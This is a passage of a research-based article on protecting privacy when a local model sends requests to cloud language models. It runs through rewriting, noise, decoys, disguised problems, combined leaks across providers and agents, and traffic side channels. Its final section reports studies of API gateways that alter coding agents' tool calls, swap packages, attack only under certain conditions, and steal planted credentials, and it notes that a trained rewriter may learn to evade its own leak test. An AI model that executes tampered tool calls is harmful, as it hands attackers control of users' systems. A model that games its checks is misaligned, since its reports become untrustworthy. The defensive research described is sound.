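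This version leaves out the identifiers and the divorce, but also the diagnosis, both drugs and the liver damage. The local model can add those facts to the finished letter, but it would still have to write the medical argument itself, which was the reason for asking a stronger model.

Li and colleagues collected 901 real requests to ChatGPT that contained personal details, and tested PAPILLON on 237 of them. They used an automatic search to improve the instructions to the local model. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the outside model, the final answer was at least as good as the original ChatGPT answer for 85.5% of requests, according to another language model. On average, the rewritten requests contained 7.5% of the personal details.

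| Method | Answers at least as good as ChatGPT's | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with personal details deleted | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Deleting the personal details and sending the rest gave worse answers than using the local model alone. PAPILLON improved on the local model by four points, a small gain on 237 requests. The quality judgements are also imprecise, since people agreed with the judging model in only 65% to 71% of the pairs that Li and colleagues checked.

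Free rewriting can also change the task. One user wanted a new version of an email, but the rewritten request was about cheap ways to travel. Another wanted a paraphrase of a message about a customer's clothes, and the rewritten request was for a paraphrase but didn't include the message.

### Noise with a formal guarantee

All three methods so far lack a mathematical limit on what the recipient can learn from the changed text. Local differential privacy provides one. The user's device changes a value at random before sending it, so that the recipient can never be sure which value it started from. If *M* is the random procedure, it satisfies ε-local differential privacy when, for any two possible inputs *x* and *x′* and any output *y*:

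Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*]

Any message the recipient sees is at most e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. At ε = 0 the message reveals nothing about the true value, and a larger ε means weaker protection.

A standard procedure called randomised response achieves this for a list of *K* possible values. It sends the true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + *K* − 1), and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Suppose that the list has ten names, and that the provider initially thinks the patient is equally likely to be Maria or Anna, and certainly one of the two:

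| ε | Chance that the true name is sent | Provider's highest possible confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 69% | 95% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, applied randomised response in two layers. One layer may change the category of a detail, such as turning a person into a company, and the other picks a value within the category. Their main experiments used a total ε of 1.0 for each detail. PRISM uses a tool such as Presidio to find the details, so the clinic's request might become:

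> Draft an appeal for IBM, 46, policy HX-20931. On 17 June, Northfield refused to pay for her etanercept. She has rheumatoid arthritis, and methotrexate damaged her liver. She is getting divorced and can't pay for it herself.

The outside model replies with an outline of at most 100 tokens, and a local model writes the full answer from the outline and the original request, so the final letter need not contain the false name and date. However, the clinic wanted a persuasive argument and would get only an outline from the stronger model.

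The privacy guarantee applies to each detail separately, and the losses add up. With five protected details at ε = 1, the bound for all of them together is ε = 5, so the probability of a given output can differ by a factor of up to e^5, about 148, depending on the original details. By Zhan and colleagues' own formula, giving the category layer a larger share of ε makes the true category more likely to be kept, although they describe this as stronger protection for the category.

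Details that the first step misses get no protection. *PAAC* states this as a general limit on every method that finds sensitive details and then changes them. If the finding step catches a fraction *r* of the details, at least 1 − *r* go out unchanged, whatever happens to the rest. At *r* = 0.9, a request with ten sensitive details would leak at least one on average. In a test that added noise to people's names, between 40% and 41% of the names leaked whether ε was 0.5 or 8, because the finding step had missed the same names in both cases.

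Zhan and colleagues use an example of two records to argue for adding noise. One record is about a person who owns a black dog, and the other is about the dog's owner. A reader can connect the records through the dog even if the name is hidden. The argument is correct, but it also applies to PRISM, which looks for names, places and dates and so would leave the dog in both records.

Noise also works poorly for tasks that depend on exact values. In *PAAC*'s example, someone has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent, which leaves $234. Noise changes the figures to $1,500 and $980, so the outside model calculates $520. On arithmetic problems, noise lowered accuracy from 86% with plain labels to between 62% and 70%, even though the system repeated each calculation on the real values. Without that repetition, accuracy was below 4%.

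Zhan and colleagues tested their system, PRISM, on 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. GPT-4o rated PRISM's answers 6.88 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.14 for an outside model given the full request and 5.09 for a local model alone. PRISM sends harmless questions to the cloud unchanged, which probably raised its average. The researchers did not measure how many private details reached the cloud.

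### Training a rewriter on what the task needs

Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a rewriter to distinguish necessary details from unnecessary ones, which none of the methods above was trained to do. They reduce contextual integrity, which judges a disclosure by its setting, to one rule: send a detail only if the outside model needs it for the task. For example, a peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a program that renames files.

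Their benchmark contains 3,167 requests. Each comes with a list of task-essential spans (pieces of text that the outside model needs) and a list of non-essential spans (sensitive text that it does not need). There are two groups:

- **General requests (2,217).** For most of these, a program first chose a task and the essential and non-essential details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a request containing them, and GPT-4o tried to recover the two lists from the text. Huang and colleagues kept the request if the lists agreed closely enough. They also added 345 requests from real users.
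- **Medical requests (950).** These are multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o marked the facts that decide the answer, then added personal details that do not affect it.

Starting from the lists makes the labels consistent, but some of the rules behind them would not suit the clinic. The program assumed that no sensitive detail was essential in the artificial translation and summarising tasks, but the sensitive details in the foreign hospital letter are the text to translate.

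Huang and colleagues used the lists to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer. For each training request, it wrote eight versions, and training made the versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward *R* is:

*R* = −1, if the rewrite contains any non-essential span

*R* = ρ^α × *L*, otherwise

Here ρ is the fraction of essential spans that the rewrite keeps. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, gives extra credit for the first few essential spans. *L* is 1 up to a target length, then falls as e^(1 − length/target), so the model can't raise its reward by adding text. A span counts as present if all its main words appear in the rewrite or if an automatic comparison finds a close enough match in meaning. An empty rewrite also gets −1.

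With an assumed α of 0.5 and the three facts that the clinic's appeal needs, the rewards would be:

| Rewrite | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three facts, at the target length | 1.00 |
| Two of the three facts, at the target length | 0.82 |
| All three facts, at 1.5 times the target length | 0.61 |
| A vague request with none of the facts | 0 |
| All three facts and the divorce | −1 |

A vague request earns more than a useful one with a single leak, so the reward treats privacy as a strict condition and not as something to trade for quality. It also gives no credit for partial improvement, since one leak costs as much as ten. An ideal rewrite of the clinic's request would be:

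> Draft an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for etanercept. The patient has rheumatoid arthritis, and methotrexate damaged her liver.

Both parts of the reward mattered. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for leaks, the share of general requests with a leak rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. When they removed the reward for keeping essential spans, the share of those spans kept in medical requests fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

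### Results on general and medical requests

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on 1,600 requests that they had not used in training, with GPT-4o as the outside model. They also included PUFT, a 2025 method by Ivoline Ngong and colleagues, in which an untrained local model identifies the task, sorts the sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and rewrites the request. In the results below, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model combined the outside answer with the original request, except for Presidio, where GPT-4o's answer was final. All figures are percentages:

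| Method | General: requests with a leak | General: essential spans kept | General: answer quality | Medical: requests with a leak | Medical: essential spans kept | Medical: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | – | – | 87.2 | – | – | 60.7 |
| Presidio | 89.6 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 1.8 | 95.3 | 64.2 |
| PAPILLON | 3.0 | 52.4 | 92.2 | 46.7 | 61.7 | 49.2 |
| PUFT | 5.1 | 40.6 | 92.7 | 28.5 | 41.9 | 62.8 |
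| Trained rewriter | 8.0 | 59.8 | 94.3 | 4.2 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o with the full request | All sent | All sent | 100 | All sent | All sent | 79.5 |

Answer quality is the share of answers that a judging model considered at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the full request.

On general requests, Presidio left at least one non-essential detail in 89.6% of samples, and the trained rewriter did so in 8.0%. This is strong evidence that filtering by type cannot remove the irrelevant personal circumstances that people mention. PAPILLON and PUFT leaked even less than the trained rewriter with the same Llama model, so the result does not show that training is necessary. PAPILLON's figure may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that PAPILLON leaked 4.6% of individual details, which would be possible only if the few requests with leaks contained unusually many details.

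The trained rewriter's advantage over other rewriters is clearest on the medical questions. PAPILLON leaked patient data in 46.7% of these cases, yet still removed so much useful information that the final answers were worse than the local model's. Its average score over both groups was 70.7, compared with 74.0 for the local model alone.

Presidio leaked information in only 1.8% of the medical questions, possibly because many of the details GPT-4o added were names, dates and similar identifiers. A real patient file contains other kinds of irrelevant information, so the clinic should not expect Presidio to do as well.

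The trained rewriter kept only about 60% of the essential spans in general requests, yet the answers were usually good because the local model could still read the original request and fill some of the gaps, and was fairly good on its own. Delegation helped weaker local models more, with an average gain of 12.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6.6 points for the Llama model.

GPT-4o and the local models in these tests date from 2024. Today's outside models might answer the same rewritten requests better, but today's local models might need less help, so the gains could be larger or smaller now. The leak rates do not depend on the outside model, because Huang and colleagues measured leaks in the request before any outside model answered it.

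### Why another measurement found leaks in 68.4%

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read each original request beside its rewritten version and report four kinds of leak. A direct leak repeats a sensitive detail almost word for word, and a semantic leak paraphrases it. An inferential leak lets the reader work out a detail that the text does not state. A combination leak consists of clues that are harmless alone but together point to a small group of people. These are the percentages of rewritten requests with each kind:

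| Method | Direct | Semantic | Inferential | Combination | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 51.8 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 34.6 | 86.2 |
| PAPILLON | 15.8 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 50.8 | 76.4 |
| PUFT | 21.0 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 39.2 | 70.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 23.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 39.6 | 68.4 |

For the trained rewriter, the judge found a leak in 68.4% of outputs, while the earlier test found one in 8.0% of general requests and 4.2% of medical ones. The earlier test searches only for the spans on the non-essential list. The judge used that list as a hint and could report any sensitive content, including inferences and combinations of details. For example, the ideal version of the clinic's request would pass the earlier test, but a judge might report a leak because few patients have that combination of diagnosis, drugs and liver damage.

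Some of the leaks the judge reported may therefore be information that the task needs. A language model can also report a risk where there is none. However, the list test probably overstates how well the trained rewriter performs, because the rewriter's training reward used nearly the same test. A model can learn to avoid the matches that a test detects without getting equally good at withholding other private information.

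The 8.0% figure is evidence that the rewriter usually removes the details that someone has marked as unnecessary, but the other 92% of requests may not be private. The 68.4% figure is evidence that most rewritten requests still contain something potentially sensitive. It does not measure how often a provider could identify the patient.

The judge's results also make the trained rewriter look less exceptional. It leads PUFT by two points, and both PUFT and PAPILLON had fewer direct leaks. In the paper's figures, direct and semantic leaks add up to 25.2% for the trained rewriter, 23.4% for PUFT and 20.0% for PAPILLON, although the paper states that the trained rewriter had the lowest combined rate. When the judge scored usefulness and the risk of identification from 0 to 1, only 11.2% of the trained rewriter's outputs scored above 0.7 for usefulness and no more than 0.5 for risk.

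### Invented details

Rewriters sometimes add sensitive details that the user never mentioned. The judge found such additions in 6.6% of the trained rewriter's outputs and 9.2% of PAPILLON's. For example, one medical question described a child who suddenly became pale and stopped running, and the trained rewriter added that the child had been playing with a pet Chihuahua.

An invented pet is harmless in most appeals, but an invented illness could lead the outside model to write an argument for the wrong treatment, which the local model might then copy into the letter. The clinic can catch some of these errors with a program that rejects the rewritten request if it contains any number, date or drug name that is not in the original. A staff member would have to look for invented symptoms and circumstances, which are harder to detect automatically.

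### Choosing a method by type of task

The results favour different methods for different tasks:

| Task | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, forms and software tools | Reversible placeholders | The outside model needs the role of each value, and the device can use the real one |
| Translating or correcting a given text | Placeholders for identifiers, or a local model | A free rewrite may lose the text itself |
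| General advice or a search for a rule | Free rewriting | Most personal circumstances are irrelevant |
| An argument from medical or legal facts | A rewriter trained to keep essential facts, with placeholders for identifiers | The sensitive facts are also the evidence |
| Statistics about many people | Noise | Random errors largely cancel out in totals, but not in a single letter |

Presidio is useful as an additional filter for any of these tasks, especially with patterns for the clinic's own file and policy numbers.

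For the appeal, the coordinator could replace the name, policy number and date with placeholders, then have a rewriter remove any mention of the divorce while keeping the diagnosis, the drugs and the liver damage. The pattern filter and the check for new facts would run on the finished message. If the rewriter cannot remove enough private detail while keeping the argument intact, the letter should stay on the clinic's computer.

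Rewriting a request can lower the quality of the answer, so the clinic should use the rewritten requests in its tests on invented appeals. Even a well-rewritten request can reveal what the clinic is trying to do.

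## What a provider can still infer

A request can reveal a secret even if it contains no names or figures. Its wording may show what the user is trying to do, and several individually harmless requests may together single out a person. Someone who watches the network can also learn from the size and timing of encrypted replies without decrypting them.

### How a request without names reveals an emergency

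In Wang and colleagues' example, the health authority replaces its hospitals' names, priorities, stocks and demands with placeholders. But it still asks how to share limited medical supplies among hospitals so that the shortage does the least harm. An authority with enough supplies would have little reason to ask this, so the provider can guess that there is an emergency.

Wang and colleagues divide task intent into context (the setting) and operation (the calculation or decision). Here the context is a health authority with hospitals and scarce supplies, and the operation is allocating a limited stock by priority. Either may be sensitive. A manufacturer may not mind a provider knowing that it runs a factory, but a request to reschedule production could reveal a coming product launch. Context can also reveal the operation, since hospitals and limited stocks suggest an allocation problem even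 if the request doesn't mention one.

### Disguising the problem

PriCon, the system that Wang and colleagues built, sends the cloud model a different problem whose solution also solves the original. For the medical supplies, it works like this:

1. **Restate the problem as mathematics.** Hospitals become "demand groups" and supplies become "resources". For each type of supply, the task is to choose the allocations *x*_h that minimise Σ *w*_h × ℓ(*d*_h − *x*_h). Here *d*_h is what hospital *h* needs, *w*_h is its priority and ℓ is the harm from a shortage. The allocations can't add up to more than the stock.
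2. **Change the calculation.** The allocation becomes a search for the cheapest path through a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each step along the path represents one hospital. The point it reaches records how much stock the authority has given out so far, and its cost is the harm from that hospital's shortage.
3. **Recast it as another story.** The graph becomes a communications network, and the request asks for the cheapest route across it.
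4. **Solve it outside.** The cloud model returns a general method or a piece of code for finding such a route.
5. **Map the answer back.** The device applies the method to the real figures, using a private table that links each part of the story to the original problem.

In the paper's example, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, their priorities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the stock is 10 units. The route passes through running totals of 6, 8 and 10, so the hospitals receive 6, 2 and 2 units. This is the best division if, for instance, harm grows with the square of the shortage. The weighted harm from the three steps is then 0.5 × 2² = 2.0, 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 and 0.2 × 5² = 5.0. These add up to 9.7, and no other division has a lower total.

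If only the context is private, PriCon skips the second step. The cloud model then receives a request to share graphics cards among AI training jobs, which is still clearly an allocation problem.

Before any message leaves the device, a local reviewer checks whether it exposes private values or the protected intent, and whether the device can translate the answer back. Follow-up questions go through the same review. If the device can't carry out the method, it asks for help in terms of the invented story, without describing what actually went wrong.

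### How often the cloud model guessed the intent

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgets and programming. Three models took the local role, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro was the cloud model. It also played the attacker, reading the whole transcript and guessing the context and the operation. These are the ranges over the three local models, with the percentage of first guesses that were right:

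| Method | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Both guessed | Rounds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private values removed | 93–96 | 95–99 | 93–96 | 1 | 0.34–0.39 million |
| 5 decoys | 9–10 | 26–30 | 6–7 | 7.8–9.0 | 2.5–2.9 million |
| 20 decoys | 3–8 | 18–30 | 3–4 | 35.9–39.8 | 11.4–12.7 million |
| PriCon, context only | 0 | 31–59 | 0 | 5.6–7.1 | 2.0 million |
| PriCon, context and operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.6–7.2 | 2.3–2.5 million |

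Removing the private values hardly hid the intent. PriCon hid both the values and the intent almost completely, but only when it disguised both. Most of the protection came from the mathematics. Even without the invented story, the attacker's first guess about a protected part was right at most 3% of the time.

Every method, including sending the original request openly, solved 100% of the subtasks, so the test showed no loss of quality but couldn't have revealed a small one. PriCon took about seven rounds instead of one and used four to five times as many tokens as sending the task openly. It can reduce this overhead by reusing a disguise from an earlier task with a similar mathematical structure. For some demanding tasks, reuse cut the number of rounds to about a fifth, but a poorly matched disguise could increase the number of tokens.

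The local models in this test were also stronger than many users could run. GPT-4o-mini is one of OpenAI's cloud models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too large for an ordinary desktop computer. A small model on an office computer might fail to find a disguise or to translate the answer back. Some disguises also leave the device with much of the work. In one example, a logic puzzle is disguised as a plan for cooking a meal, and the request states that all forbidden combinations of steps have already been removed, so the device has to apply the puzzle's rules itself.

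The attacker also saw only the text, whereas a real provider knows which account sent the request and might wonder why a health authority needs to route data through a communications network.

PriCon is unsuitable for questions whose answers depend on the context, such as what a particular medicine does. Wang and colleagues suggest answering these from a local knowledge base. PriCon is also hard to use on complex tasks with no known equivalent calculation. The clinic could use it to schedule patients and treatment rooms, but not to write the appeal, because the letter has to argue for etanercept specifically. For that, the clinic must either write the letter locally or accept that the provider will recognise a dispute with an insurer.

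### Hiding the real request among decoys

When PriCon can't disguise a question, such as one about a medicine, the device can send decoys (invented requests) along with it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses decoys in PrivShield, part of a home assistant. Commands to such an assistant can reveal how a person spends the whole evening. Someone who asks for a cool living room and the television at nine, then for locked doors and a comfortable bedroom at ten, has probably gone to bed by half past ten.

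PrivShield contacts the cloud only if the user rejects the local model's plan and agrees to get outside help. The local model removes personal details from the command and paraphrases it. It then invents unrelated commands, shuffles them with the real one and sends them all in a single message. Without the paraphrasing, an attacker could pick out the real command as the only one written by a person. The cloud model answers every command, and the device keeps only the answer to the real one.

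The researchers tried 2, 4, 9 and 19 decoys, for which a blind guess would be right 33%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. The attacker, GPT-4, was told that each set contained one real command. It identified that command less often when there were more decoys or when a stronger local model wrote them. But each extra decoy adds delay and cost.

A newer system, *GS-Chaff* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the number of decoys to the question. A small local model decides how general to make the sensitive terms and how many requests to send in total, up to ten. In a test on legal questions, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo tried to find the real question in each batch, and a third model made the final choice. That choice was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for random guessing. GPT-4o's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 87.0% without protection to 86.5% with it.

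Preparing each question took 324 tokens and 2.6 seconds on the device, compared with 785 tokens and 4.8 seconds when the system always sent five requests. These figures exclude the provider's charges, which also cover the decoys. Another set of results in the paper implies that the attacker found the real legal question only about 9% to 10% of the time, well below chance. This is inconsistent with the 22.5% figure, which is more believable.

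*SharedRequest* (2026) describes mixing real prompts with altered versions and grouping those that contain equivalent instructions, to lower the cost by spreading it across a large batch. A small clinic would probably have too few requests of its own to fill such a batch.

As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the provider reads every request in the batch, including the real one, and the decoys hide only which request reflects the user's intent. If the clinic's real request describes an unusual patient, a reader who knows that patient will recognise the case however many decoys accompany it.

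Repeated requests can also reveal the real topic. Suppose the clinic asks about the same appeal on two days, each time with four new decoys drawn at random from 100 other topics. There is an 85% chance that the appeal will be the only topic in both batches. The clinic could reuse the same decoy topics for the whole job, but the local model would then have to continue each invented story convincingly. Zhou and colleagues tested single batches and left linking batches over time to future research.

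### Details that identify a patient together

Information about who a patient is can leak in a similar way, one harmless detail at a time. Suppose that a region has 1,000,000 people, and that one in 80 was born in the patient's birth year, one in 50 lives in the patient's district, and one in 1,000 has the patient's condition. All these numbers are assumed. If the three details are independent, the expected number of people who match all of them is:

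1,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.25

The patient is certainly one match, so 0.25 is really the expected number of other people who match. The chance that there are none, and that the patient is unique, is about 78%. The clinic might try to prevent this by dividing the details between two providers:

| Who has the details | Details | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Birth year and district | 250 |
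| Provider B | Birth year and condition | 12.5 |
| Anyone who has both sets | All three | 0.25 |

Neither provider can single out the patient alone, but together they probably could if they knew that the two requests concern the same person. The shared birth year and the timing of the requests, sent from the same clinic on the same afternoon, are clues that they do. To name the patient, the providers would also need another source, such as a membership list or a neighbour's knowledge.

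Real details are rarely independent. If the condition were four times as common among people born in that year, provider B would have 50 matches, and the expected number of other people who match all three details would rise to one. The chance that the patient is unique would fall to about 37%. If the condition were instead rarer in the patient's age group, the patient would be more likely to be unique.

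### When several providers protect privacy

Dividing the work can therefore protect the patient, as long as no one puts the pieces back together. There are several ways in which this could happen:

- **A shared gateway.** A rented gateway that carries both requests has all three details and 0.25 expected matches.
- **A shared account or purchaser.** If the clinic buys both models through one cloud company, that company may handle both requests. Separate accounts in the clinic's name are safer, but anyone who obtains both companies' logs will know which records to compare.
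- **Repeated requests.** Suppose that each detail appears in five requests, and that the coordinator sends every request to one of three providers at random. A given provider has then received any one detail with a probability of 87% and all three with a probability of about 65%.

The coordinator can prevent the last problem by assigning each detail about a patient to one provider for the whole job. If it records what each provider has received, it can also estimate the number of matches before it sends the next message. A provider can't combine a new request with one it no longer has, so how long it keeps requests also matters.

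Leaving out a detail is usually better than sending it to a different company. The appeal needs to include the patient's condition but not the district or birth year, and 1,000 people in the region have that condition. However, the clinic's account can also help identify the patient. If the provider knows which clinic is asking, and the clinic has 5,000 patients with the same mix of conditions as the region, the expected number of matches is only five.

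A filter that searches for names and numbers won't detect this danger. Grötzner and Tippe (2026) argue in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* that such filters are fundamentally insufficient because ordinary contextual details can identify someone. They propose a gateway where a language model follows a written codebook based on the "motivated intruder" test of whether a determined outsider could work out who the person is. A coordinator could apply the same test to everything a provider has received, not just the latest message.

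### Leaks across several agents

A limit on each message does not guarantee a limit on the whole job. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses agents that work in sequence, each with its own sensitive data. It measures the leak from each agent by mutual information, which is how much an output reduces uncertainty about the secret. The limit for agent *i*, with output *O*_i and secret *S*_i, is:

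*I*(*O*_i; *S*_i) ≤ ε_i

Even if every agent stays within its own leakage limit, the whole system can leak much more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

The patient example shows a simpler version of this problem. Picking one person out of a million takes about 19.9 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Provider A receives 12.0 bits and provider B receives 16.3. Each request would stay under a 17-bit limit, but the three details together contain 21.9 bits, enough to identify the patient in most cases.

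*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured such leaks in 119 invented scenarios. Several agents each held one table that was harmless on its own, such as customer numbers and names, purchases, or insurance claims, and an attacking agent questioned them in turn. In one scenario, the attacker could discover that a man with no diagnosed heart condition had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and conclude that he was worried about his heart.

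When the agents only reasoned step by step about each question, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. In one defence, each agent considered what the questioner might already know and be trying to find out. This blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive questions, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell to between 53% and 62%, compared with 65% to 76% for simpler methods. In a second defence, the agents shared their records of past questions and any of them could veto an answer. This blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions, and the agents completed 66% to 70% of harmless tasks.

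The attacker in these tests received a correct plan for combining the tables, so the results are closer to a worst case than to typical conditions. The attacker also questioned agents that held the data, whereas the clinic's providers would have to pool what the clinic had sent them. A shared record would probably help the clinic too. Its coordinator is better placed than these agents because it composes every outgoing message and can keep a complete record without asking anyone. Few systems seem to use such a record. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on single steps handle combined disclosures less well than any other kind of leak.

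### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone outside the job, such as an internet service provider, a government or a person on the same Wi-Fi network, can watch the clinic's encrypted traffic. TLS hides the words but not the size of each message. Many services stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The observer then sees a sequence of message sizes and delays that varies with the subject.

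McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this sequence reveals the topic of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, put each to 28 models 100 times, and mixed the recorded traffic with traffic from 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

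Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier catches, over all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect score is 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and lower still for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%.

Real surveillance is harder because the target topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or projected how the attack would perform with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the attacker could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because, at 10% recall, one false alarm in 100,000 ordinary conversations would halve the precision, and the study had fewer than 12,000 ordinary questions, too few to measure such a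 low rate reliably. The test also covered only one topic. But the attack improved with more training data, and a real observer could watch the same user for months.

After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. Cloudflare had done the same after an earlier attack that reconstructed replies from their token lengths. On GPT-4o-mini, hosted by Microsoft, the padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, think the remaining risk is probably not practical with current techniques. Their own projections give this some support, because with a score of 93.4%, the projected precision for the same model was only 2.3% at 10% recall, so almost every alarm would be false.

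Other defences were also only partly effective. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered that model's score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

A simpler remedy is for the clinic's coordinator to switch streaming off and request the complete reply, since it can wait, whereas a person likes to see the words appear. The observer then sees roughly one total size and one total delay. These can still reveal information. For example, one earlier attack that the study reviews used the total response time to infer which language a model was translating into.

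Web searches can reveal what a user asked, even if the model runs on the clinic's computer. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) examines how an observer can reconstruct a user's prompt from the traffic of an agent that visits websites. The paper proposes running decoy searches at the same time. A single decoy lowered a judging model's score for the reconstructions by 0.23. The paper also suggests a VPN (virtual private network), which hides the sites from the local network but means the clinic must trust the VPN company instead. The clinic can avoid many of these searches by keeping its own copies of insurers' policies and treatment guidelines.

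## Securing the gateway and limiting what replies can do

An observer on the network sees only the size and timing of the clinic's traffic, but a gateway handles the text itself and passes back the replies. If the coordinator acts on those replies, anyone who can change them can influence what happens on the clinic's computer. Even an unaltered reply can contain an instruction that a stranger planted in a document. The clinic therefore has to ensure that the provider's replies arrive unaltered and limit what any reply can make the coordinator do.

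### How a gateway can change a reply unnoticed

A rented gateway decrypts everything that passes between the clinic and a provider, so TLS can't detect changes made to messages inside the gateway. Stricter certificate checks don't help, because they only confirm that the clinic has reached the gateway it chose.

Gateways can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about a study of such services, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, which uses the commercial gateway OpenRouter to reach the company that hosts the model. Each of them can read and change everything that passes through it, but the developer knows only the reseller.

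The most dangerous changes a gateway can make to a reply are to its tool calls, which are structured requests for the coordinator to do something such as run a command, open a file or send a message. The gateway can alter a tool call's content while keeping its structure valid. The coordinator never receives the original, so it can't compare the two.

### A test of 428 gateways

Liu, Shou and colleagues describe *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026) as the first systematic study of these attacks. They distinguish two basic types. A gateway can insert malicious content into a reply, or it can copy secrets from the traffic without changing it. The first type has two variants that are harder to detect. In one, the gateway substitutes a malicious software package for the one the agent is about to install. In the other, it inserts malicious content only under certain conditions, so a short test finds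 nothing wrong.

The researchers bought 28 paid gateways from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected another 400 free ones from public communities. According to the blog post, they opened an account with each gateway and used it to run a coding agent in an isolated test environment. They executed every tool call the gateways returned and watched for suspicious changes and connections. They also exposed planted credentials to the gateways, which nobody had a legitimate reason to use.

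| Behaviour | Paid gateways (28) | Free gateways (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into replies | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

These figures are minimum counts. One of the two conditional gateways behaved normally for its first 50 requests, and others may have waited for conditions that the test never met. The test would also have missed a gateway that copied a credential without using it, or one that copied private text, which is the clinic's main concern.

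The sample represents only one part of the market. Most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates, and the researchers excluded enterprise and invitation-only services. The study did not test managed services such as Amazon Bedrock, so its results do not measure the risk of using them. One of the 28 paid resellers was bad, a rate of 3.6%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%.

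An honest gateway can also send traffic somewhere unsafe. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected gateways as decoys, and other people's services began to route traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and received 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The users had probably never heard of the gateways that had access to their work. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could carry out tool calls without asking its user.

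### Defences on the user's computer

The study tested three defences that a customer can install without help from the gateway or provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved websites or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log keeps a record of requests and replies, for investigation after an attack. The blog post reports these results:

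| Defence | Altered commands | Replaced packages | Conditional attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | – |

The test data came from the researchers' own scripts, not from real attacks. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the policy gate and used only approved sources, the gate stopped none of the attacks. If a gateway altered 10 of every 10,000 replies, screening would flag about nine of them, along with about 670 harmless replies, so only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

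Liu and colleagues also tried their attacks on four agent programs. Nearly all the altered tool calls arrived in a valid form, but this did not show whether the agents would carry them out. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* They wrote 400 malicious changes and tried them on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The simplest attack replaced the whole reply, while subtler ones also rewrote the explanation to match the new action. Without extra safeguards, none of the four agents resisted any of the four kinds of attack. A list of approved commands and a review by another language model each helped, but neither stopped every attack.

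Both studies concern coding agents, and their defences would protect the clinic less. For example, a gateway could change the appeal deadline in a reply from 60 days to 90. The altered sentence would contain no command or package for a policy gate to block, and it would look no more unusual than the original. None of the three defences would stop a gateway from reading the request either, because the gateway receives it before any reply exists.

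### The LiteLLM compromise

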